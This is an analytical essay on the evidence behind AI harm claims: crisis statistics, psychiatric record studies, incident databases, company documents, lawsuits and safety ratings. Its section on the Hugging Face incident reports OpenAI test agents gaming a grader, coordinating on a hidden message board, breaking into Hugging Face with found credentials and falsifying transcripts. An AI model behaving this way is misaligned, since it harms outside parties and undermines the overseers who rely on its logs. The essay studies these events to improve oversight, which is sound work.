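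Image counts also don't measure how many people saw the images. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children that CCDH had identified were still online on January 15. An image that stays up for two weeks can do more damage than one that X removes within an hour, but each adds one to the count. Outsiders also depend on the platform for data. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research by the group AlgorithmWatch into such images, many of which came from tools other than Grok.

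### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT's logs

Companies can study private conversations that outsiders can't see. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and estimated how many users show signs of a crisis. As reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the shares of weekly active users were:

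| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Number, if there are 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thinking or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI called these rough estimates and warned that the categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The weekly numbers also can't be turned into yearly totals. If 1.2 million people show suicidal signs every week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are always the same people, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

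The share also depends on the denominator. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a seventh of the share of users who do. A person in crisis may also send dozens of messages about other things, so the share of messages is a poor measure of how many people are in crisis.

With shares this small, a few false alarms among healthy users can account for much of the total. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had no symptoms, false alarms would make up 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points for psychosis and mania. But the method would also miss anyone in crisis who talked to ChatGPT only about homework.

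Even a perfect count of crises in ChatGPT conversations wouldn't show whether ChatGPT caused any of them. Suppose 0.5% of people have suicidal thoughts in any given week, with or without chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 4 million people. If 30% of them mentioned it to ChatGPT, OpenAI would find 1.2 million, which matches its estimate, even though ChatGPT had caused none of the cases. The count would be the same if ChatGPT had caused 100,000 of the cases and slightly fewer of the other people had mentioned their thoughts. Telling the chatbot may also have helped some users, and their logs would look the same.

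OpenAI could learn more by following the same users over time. If signs of delusion usually appeared after weeks of heavy use, rather than before it, the product would be a more plausible cause.

Combining these shares with scores from OpenAI's safety tests would not reliably show how many people receive bad answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health tests around cases that its models handled poorly, and that the error rates don't represent average use. If a model gave a bad answer in 10% of test conversations about suicide, it would not follow that 120,000 of the 1.2 million people received bad answers every week.

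### Newer figures from OpenAI

In May 2026, Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* still cited the October 2025 estimate of more than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. By October 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Applying the old shares to the new total would assume that the users are similar and that a year of changes to the product did not affect what people tell it.

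OpenAI's first report on teenagers, also from October 2026, measures exposure. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. The average of under 15 minutes a day is a poor guide to risk if harm is concentrated in that small group. If ChatGPT had 10 million teenage users, for example, 2% would be 200,000 people.

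OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those conversations would have ended anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group of equally long conversations and compare how many stopped.

OpenAI may already have a better count of serious cases. Engadget describes a feature that lets adult users name a friend whom OpenAI can alert if the user seems likely to harm themselves. Trained staff review each case before OpenAI sends an alert. The number of cases staff confirm, divided by the number of people who turned on the feature, would be more reliable than an automated flag. However, people who choose to use the feature may differ from other users.

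### Why 38 in 54,000 isn't a rate of harm

Health records give more direct evidence of outcomes because a clinician has met the patient. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 people who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Among more than 10 million notes, 181 notes about 126 patients contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or a similar term. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements.

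Researchers identified 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. The notes also described 32 patients whose use seemed constructive. Aarhus University's *New research* gives examples such as understanding symptoms and easing loneliness.

The Danish figure of 38 out of 54,000 patients, or 0.07%, isn't a rate of harm among chatbot users, because the 54,000 include patients who never used a chatbot. The 38 also exclude patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots or didn't mention them in the notes. OpenAI's share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence.

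The missing data could change the rate greatly. To illustrate with invented figures, if a fifth of the patients had used a chatbot, the denominator would be about 10,800 and the rate would be 0.35%. If clinicians had also recorded only one harmful case in ten, there would be 380 cases and the rate would be 3.5%, 50 times the original 0.07%. The rate could also be lower if some of the 38 patients would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

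The 126 patients are also a poor denominator, because a psychiatrist has more reason to write down that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's delusion than that it helped with a recipe. The resulting 30% therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots harm the patients who use them, and the 38 harmful cases and 32 constructive ones don't show that harm and benefit are about equally common.

The number of relevant notes rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff, and he believes that most cases go unrecorded. Aarhus University reports that the researchers don't claim to have shown direct causation. Østergaard still considers the evidence strong enough to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful with chatbots. That advice is reasonable even without a known rate of harm, since patients lose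 little by being careful, but it is a precaution and doesn't show how many people chatbots harm.

### Psychosis in the Vanderbilt records

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an American study published in June 2026, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms related to AI. It kept 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and three raters read their notes.

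The raters classed 28 of the 73 patients as having "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had talked to a chatbot. A patient can believe that an AI is controlling him without ever having used one, just as patients in the past had delusions about radio or television. A keyword search alone would count him as a possible victim of chatbots, so someone has to read the notes.

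In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the raters judged that the AI had mainly amplified distorted ideas the patient already had. That fits the Danish finding on delusions, but the raters were inferring a cause from notes clinicians had written for other purposes. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. People may be more vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also ask more about recent events during a first episode, and so record more chatbot use.

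The study also notes that most of the cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattering users. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o. About 23 of the study's 40 months fell after the release, so 57% of cases would be expected then even if the rate of cases had stayed the same. Growth in users and in doctors' awareness would raise that share. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28 patients, and a doctor who writes "ChatGPT" may not know which model the patient was using.

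A stronger study would ask every new patient and a group of similar people without psychosis the same questions about chatbot use. Suppose that 60 of 200 patients with a first episode had been heavy users, compared with 30 of 200 people in the comparison group. The odds of heavy use would be about 2.4 times as high among the patients (60 to 140) as in the comparison group (30 to 170). Researchers would still need to establish that the heavy use began before the first symptoms, since someone who is becoming ill may sleep less and spend the nights talking to a chatbot.

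### Incident databases and the press

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many products, and many of their entries start with a news story. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize news articles about incidents and explain why each one qualifies. The explanation in OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) begins with what "the article" describes. An entry can appear without an investigator contacting the victims or examining the product.

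Mistakes can enter at this stage. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, another entry on the same episode, states that Grok shared around 3 million non-consensual images, although CCDH had said explicitly that it didn't assess consent. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official views, but a researcher who copies the entry into a spreadsheet could easily leave out both this warning and CCDH's.

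The two entries also show why counting entries is a poor way to measure harm. A single episode produced at least two entries, and an entry about one injured person counts as much as an entry about 3 million images.

Databases that depend on the press also make famous products look more dangerous. A story about ChatGPT can interest more readers than one about an obscure app, and a victim's family is more likely to recognize the name. Suppose that a famous product has 100 million users, an obscure one has 1 million, and each injures 10 users per million. If the press reports 20% of the famous product's 1,000 injuries and 2% of the obscure product's 10, a database will have about 200 entries for the first and probably none for the second. Even after dividing the expected number of entries by the number of users, the famous product would appear ten times as dangerous.

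Lists of deaths have the same problem. Digital Trends reports that The Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and that other AI models were implicated in some cases. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would die that way even if ChatGPT had no effect. Reporters could have learned about the conversations of only a tiny fraction of those people. The seven suicides are cases that came to light through families, courts and journalists, so the count can't show whether ChatGPT users die by suicide more or less often than other people.

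Drug-safety researchers face a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects, and they can partly correct for fame by comparing the mix of reports instead of the totals. If 40 of a chatbot's 200 entries concern self-harm (20%), compared with 50 of 1,000 entries for all other chatbots (5%), self-harm's share of entries is four times as high for the first chatbot. Fame would not affect this ratio if it multiplied all of the first chatbot's entries equally. But if one widely reported death leads journalists to look for and find similar stories about the same chatbot, the ratio will rise even if the chatbot is no more dangerous than before.

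## Evidence from company documents

Developers have records that outsiders can't see, including test results from before a release, warnings from staff, and what their software detected in users' conversations. Most of these records show what a company knew and what it could have done, which matters to a court deciding whether the company was careless or dishonest. But how careful a company was doesn't establish whether its product caused harm. Of these records, only internal experiments and detailed logs provide much evidence about that.

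### What each kind of document can prove

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test results from before release | Which dangerous or faulty behavior the company knew about | How often users met that behavior |
| Records of launch decisions | Who objected, who overruled them and what alternatives they had | Whether a delay would have prevented any harm |
| Rules for the model's behavior | What the company wanted or allowed | Whether the model followed the rules |
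| Monitoring flags | What the company's software noticed, and when | Whether the flags were right and whether anyone read them |
| Internal research | The effect of a feature on users, if the research had a control group | Whether that effect explains one person's injury |
| Incident logs | What a model did, and in what order | What it would have done under other conditions |

Suppose a product manager writes a memo before a launch, warning that the new version of a chatbot flatters users and might make delusions worse. If the company launches it anyway and a user becomes delusional, the memo is strong evidence that the company had a warning. But it doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to the delusion, because the manager wrote it before the launch and could have guessed wrong.

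An experiment would be better evidence. Suppose the company gave the new version to a million random users and kept another million on the old one. If its software then flagged signs of a crisis in 600 users of the new version and 400 users of the old, the relative risk would be 1.5, and chance would almost never produce such a gap. Someone would still have to check that the flags mean the same thing in both groups, because people may confide more in a flattering chatbot, which would raise the number of flags even if crises were no more common.

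Flags can also show that a company had a chance to step in for a particular user, and the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI uses them this way. However, a flag proves only that software detected something. Whether a person at the company saw it is usually documented in another record.

A company's internal rules can prove what it allowed its chatbots to do. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot answers for staff. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said those passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

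When a tester gets a chatbot to flirt with a child's account, the company's own rules can show whether it permitted the conversation. If it did, the company has a much weaker case that its safeguards failed by accident. But the rules don't show how many children had such conversations or whether the chatbots followed the rules. To answer those questions, researchers need usage logs and tests like those CCDH and CNN ran with accounts of 13-year-olds.

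### How outsiders get to see the documents

In a lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents through a process called discovery. The documents can include private messages and test results that a company would not publish. But discovery is slow, and courts often let companies keep the material confidential, so the public may see only the passages that lawyers quote in their filings.

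Whistleblowers can be faster, but they take a personal risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of nine developers by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had no clear channel for whistleblower reports. The absence of whistleblowers at a company is therefore only weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

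Regulators can also demand documents. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require them from developers of general-purpose models, and it has been able to enforce the Act against those developers since August 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks, including those from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague frameworks are harder to violate, so the law may encourage companies to write them.

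Companies can also let outsiders examine non-public information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, more direct access to such information than it had received in earlier work. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them very robust. The companies' public products would not have provided enough evidence for this conclusion. METR ran another round from August to October 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

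### What came of the September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to carry this out, though so far only one evaluator has full access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The report adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's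 findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. This arrangement seems to conflict with Anthropic's own stated standard that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

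OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord several developers had signed in late September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

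Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves, as they were in the most detailed outside review so far.

### How METR reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face

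In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

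OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that the specified flaw can't be used in 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they could all install software from the same internal store, called Artifactory.

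On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory, and it used a folder name to ask for help. Other agents found the folder and replied by creating more. Within three hours of the first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. As far as METR could tell, submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI wasn't running that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool it, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

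One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on July 10. Early the next day, it got the company's servers to disclose files, and participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By that afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack, but this share understates how readily they joined. METR counted 533 agents already active on the board, and more than 90% of them took part. At most about 50 of the 500 agents that stayed out were in this group. Most of the others presumably stopped before the attack or arrived too late, so they didn't have the same opportunity.

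To find out why agents joined, METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that did so in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or computing infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
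| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The transcripts nonetheless show that the agents did not mistake the attack for part of their task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another decided the activity was malicious and did not take part.

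### What the logs can't explain

These records are much better evidence about cause than a memo or a policy, because they show each step and the reasoning that accompanied it. They still don't show what the agents would have done in different circumstances. METR thinks that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Running the same agents on tasks that all have solutions would test this, but METR couldn't, because OpenAI had shut down the research model that powered about 95% of the attackers.

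Training may also have taught the research agents to look for a message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) discloses that an earlier, unintended board existed while they were in training. OpenAI could test this explanation by training a similar model without the runs in which that board existed. METR's terms excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training.

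The 95% figure depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with the research model and how many with GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other attackers, so it also does not show that the research model was more dangerous.

The evidence had two unusual weaknesses. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The ones it found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out more convincing forgeries. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent was acting deceptively.

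OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, and it could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a review could discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. In comments on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that a review done on these terms should not be called independent. The terms give more reason to doubt that the review is complete than to doubt its findings about the agents, which it supports with extensive records.

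### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the outside review. For the question of what the company knew, that account is the more important document. It describes several warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
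- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaws it had found.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on July 19, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on July 20.

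OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. That is good evidence that it could have acted sooner, but responding to some warnings may have done more to prevent the attack than responding to others. Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that carried it out started later and used a different flaw in Artifactory. Keeping the tests paused after July 5 would have prevented it, because the attack came from the runs that OpenAI launched when it resumed testing.

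OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its key findings. But METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, and didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Outsiders can therefore check OpenAI's account of what the agents did against METR's, but they depend mostly on OpenAI for what the staff knew.

### Eight states against OpenAI

Three months after the attack, OpenAI's account of it became evidence in court. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company, each in its own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for claiming its products were safe when they were harmful.

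The table sorts the main allegations by the evidence Bernard and Hendrix describe and adds the kind of internal record that could confirm or refute each one.

| Allegation | What it rests on | Record that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents | Public statements and the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings | Test results that OpenAI had when it made the claims |
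| OpenAI should have known of dangers and tested too little before releases | Whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs | Test schedules and launch decisions |
| OpenAI broke a promise to give more computing power to safety research | A public pledge | Records of how it divided its computing power |
| OpenAI used flattery and humanlike emotion to make users dependent | How its models behave | Design documents and experiments on how long users stay |
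| Agents committed computer crimes | OpenAI's published admissions about Hugging Face | The complete logs |

Only the allegation about insufficient testing appears to rely mainly on people with inside knowledge. Most of the others rely on what OpenAI published or what anyone can observe in its products. This is normal at the start of a lawsuit, before discovery.

Public statements can be enough to show what OpenAI promised, but the states will need what its staff wrote at the time to show that the company knew otherwise. The claim about dependence needs internal evidence most, because a model can turn out flattering without anyone intending it. The states' case would be much stronger if OpenAI had found in an experiment that flattery kept users online longer, and then launched the more flattering version for that reason. If staff had tried to reduce the flattery and failed, it would look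 more like a defect than a deliberate choice.

The suits also give examples of harm, including suicides, violence and bad medical advice. Proof that OpenAI misled parents wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these harms. The eight suits also aren't independent evidence, because the states share lawyers and large parts of the complaints are identical. An error in one is probably in all of them.

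Bernard and Hendrix published their analysis four days after the suits were filed, while a defendant usually has several weeks to answer a complaint in court. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has already answered one of the points, saying that the models lacked the safeguards of its public products and that the attack didn't affect customer data. If that is right, the incident is evidence about how OpenAI runs its tests, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT is unsafe for a family.

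### Ratings built from published documents

Several groups turn company documents into scores for people who won't read the documents themselves. SaferAI, which also produced the estimates of cyberattack damage, rated the safety frameworks of 12 developers. Stelling and colleagues adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each a weight. They scored every framework on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and published a quotation and a reason for each score so that others could check it.

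Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice on each criterion from the 12 frameworks would have scored 51%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), at 75% versus 20%.

These scores measure what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ from its documents. For example, a company that promised ten safety tests and ran four would score better than one that promised none and ran eight. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

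The Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators in six areas, which cover companies' promises as well as the tests they ran and the results of outside benchmarks. The institute collected public material up to June 3, 2026, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each area using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

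| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Meta has a better framework than Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud but a worse grade for current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and the company's record of incidents. A company with better documents can therefore behave worse, and the overall score doesn't show this. The current harms grade is more relevant to someone choosing a chatbot, although it also covers matters such as military use that have little to do with a chatbot's answers.

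Small differences in the overall score mean very little. If all seven experts graded every area and the areas count equally, one expert marking Z.ai 0.3 points lower in two areas would have put it behind Alibaba Cloud. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

Both ratings put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because they draw on many of the same public documents. The institute's grade for safety frameworks also uses the same four headings as SaferAI's. Neither group could observe the companies' work directly. The institute rated Anthropic and OpenAI highest on evidence from before June 3, and within two months both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

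### Who chooses the record, and who keeps one

A lawyer who receives 10,000 messages about a launch will quote the 20 most alarming, and the company will respond with the 20 most reassuring. Both selections can be accurate. To judge them, a reader needs to know how many people objected, whether they had relevant expertise, what the company did next and how often staff object to launches. If someone writes a worried memo before nine out of ten launches, a worried memo before a harmful launch is poor evidence that the danger stood out at the time.

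Some company messages no longer exist. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports that in February OpenAI accused xAI of telling employees to use tools that automatically delete messages, even while xAI was planning to sue. The accusation comes from xAI's opponent in the case and is not a court finding. The suit was about competition rather than safety, but automatic deletion would also remove evidence in a case about an injury. If a company's staff had warned of a danger in deleted messages, it would look as if nobody had noticed it. American courts can let a jury assume that lost messages were unfavorable to the company, but generally only if the company destroyed them on purpose.

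Conversely, companies that keep and publish good records can look more dangerous than companies that don't. Suppose one developer checks 10,000 agent runs and reports 40 incidents, while another checks only 100 runs of an equally risky agent. The second developer should expect 0.4 incidents and would most likely report none, so the first would look reckless because it checked more runs. OpenAI's account of its early warnings is now in the public record alongside eight lawsuits, and a company that had published nothing would have given the states less to quote.

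The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of learning about many of them. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. To allow comparisons, the logs would also have to include how many runs each company checked and how.

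## Attributing a harm to one model

To trace an injury to one AI model, an investigator has to establish which model the person used, whether a model like that can cause that kind of injury (which lawyers call general causation), and whether it did so in this case (specific causation). Courts spend most of their time on the two causation questions, but an investigator who misidentifies the model may collect strong evidence about one the person never used.

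### Why a product name isn't enough

OpenAI has run ChatGPT on many different models since 2022. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT at first refused to answer a user's questions about illegal drugs, but that an updated model began coaching him through drug use in 2024. If so, a safety test of the earlier version would have been a poor guide to how the updated model behaved.

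Companies also change models without renaming them. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on April 11 of that year, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence that the model flattered its users. But OpenAI was explaining an update that it released on April 25, two weeks after Adam died, and withdrew within days. The admission is therefore weak evidence about the version Adam used. That version may have flattered users too, but the family needs other evidence to show it.

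Even courts can get a model's name wrong. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes a federal ruling that calls the model in another case "GPT-o4". The judge probably meant GPT-4o, but OpenAI also sold a model called o4-mini.

A single conversation can involve several models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router, software that chooses a model for each message. The next month, OpenAI said it would send some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers. A user who asked about homework and then about suicide could therefore get answers from two different models.

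Chatbots also use other models in the background. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's last photograph, which showed the means of his suicide, at 0% for self-harm. If that is right, the image classifier failed, and its failure is separate from any fault in GPT-4o's reply.

Open models are even harder to identify, because anyone can download one, train it further, compress it and sell it inside an app under a new name. If the app harms someone, the cause may be the original model or the changes made to it. Investigators can send the same messages to the original and the altered copy. If the original refuses 95% of them and the copy refuses 10%, the changes are the more likely cause.

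### Records that identify a model

The best evidence is the provider's log, which can record the exact version that wrote each reply, the hidden instructions it had and the filters that were on. Only the provider has this log, and it may delete it after a fixed period, so a lawyer has to ask for it early. Users can also download their ChatGPT history, which labels each reply with the name of the model that wrote it, but the label doesn't distinguish between two updates released under the same name.

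A watermark can link a text to a company without the company's logs. Google, for example, watermarks text from Gemini. The detector identifies only the holder of the secret key used to make the watermark, so a company that uses one key for all its models can't tell them apart this way. The detector also needs a fairly long passage, and a user can remove the watermark by rewriting the text.

For images, some companies attach provenance data, a signed record of the tool that made the file. A valid record is strong evidence of origin, but a missing one proves little because screenshots and many websites remove the data.

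### Testing which model an interface serves

When a company claims to offer a particular model, outsiders can check the claim with a statistical test. They send the same prompts many times to the company's interface and to a trusted copy of the model. If both run the same model with the same settings, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. The test rejects the claim if the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

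Gao, Liang and Guestrin evaluated a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*, a 2025 conference paper. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, such as compressing the model, so it would miss a typical alteration about 23% of the time. When they applied it to 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the published weights. If all 31 had served the unaltered model, a test with a 5% false positive rate would have flagged only one or two.

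A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model for a cheaper one, because the company may instead have compressed it to save memory or used a different setting. Either change could still matter to someone tracing an injury. A compressed model, for example, may have weaker safeguards than the original.

Another method, LLMmap, published at a security conference in 2025, tries to identify an unknown model from its answers to a few prepared questions. In its developers' tests, it distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight questions. That is accurate enough for choosing which app to investigate, but it's a weak basis for blaming one company without other evidence. The method may also match a newly altered copy of an open model to the original, which would direct suspicion at the original's developer.

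A company can make such tests less effective by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sends one in ten, nine-tenths of the sampled answers are genuine, and a tester needs far more answers to detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text are poor at detecting partial substitution. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each word are stronger, but many companies don't reveal those probabilities.

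These tests also identify only the model that an interface serves now. If someone was injured in April 2025 and the company has since replaced the model, new queries can't show which model was running then. Investigators could compare the saved conversation with replies from old models, but they would need working copies of those models. A reply also depends on the earlier conversation and on anything the product had stored about the user.

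### Whether such a model can cause such harm

Evidence of general causation usually comes from experiments or from comparisons of large groups. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage them, so they would have to compare suicide rates among similar people who did and didn't use the product. The Danish record study and OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis had no such comparison group, so neither provides the relative risk that a court would want.

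There is better evidence that a model like GPT-4o could behave dangerously. On the day of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions on single-message tests, but 73.5% on a later test that used conversations. The later test was also designed to be harder, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

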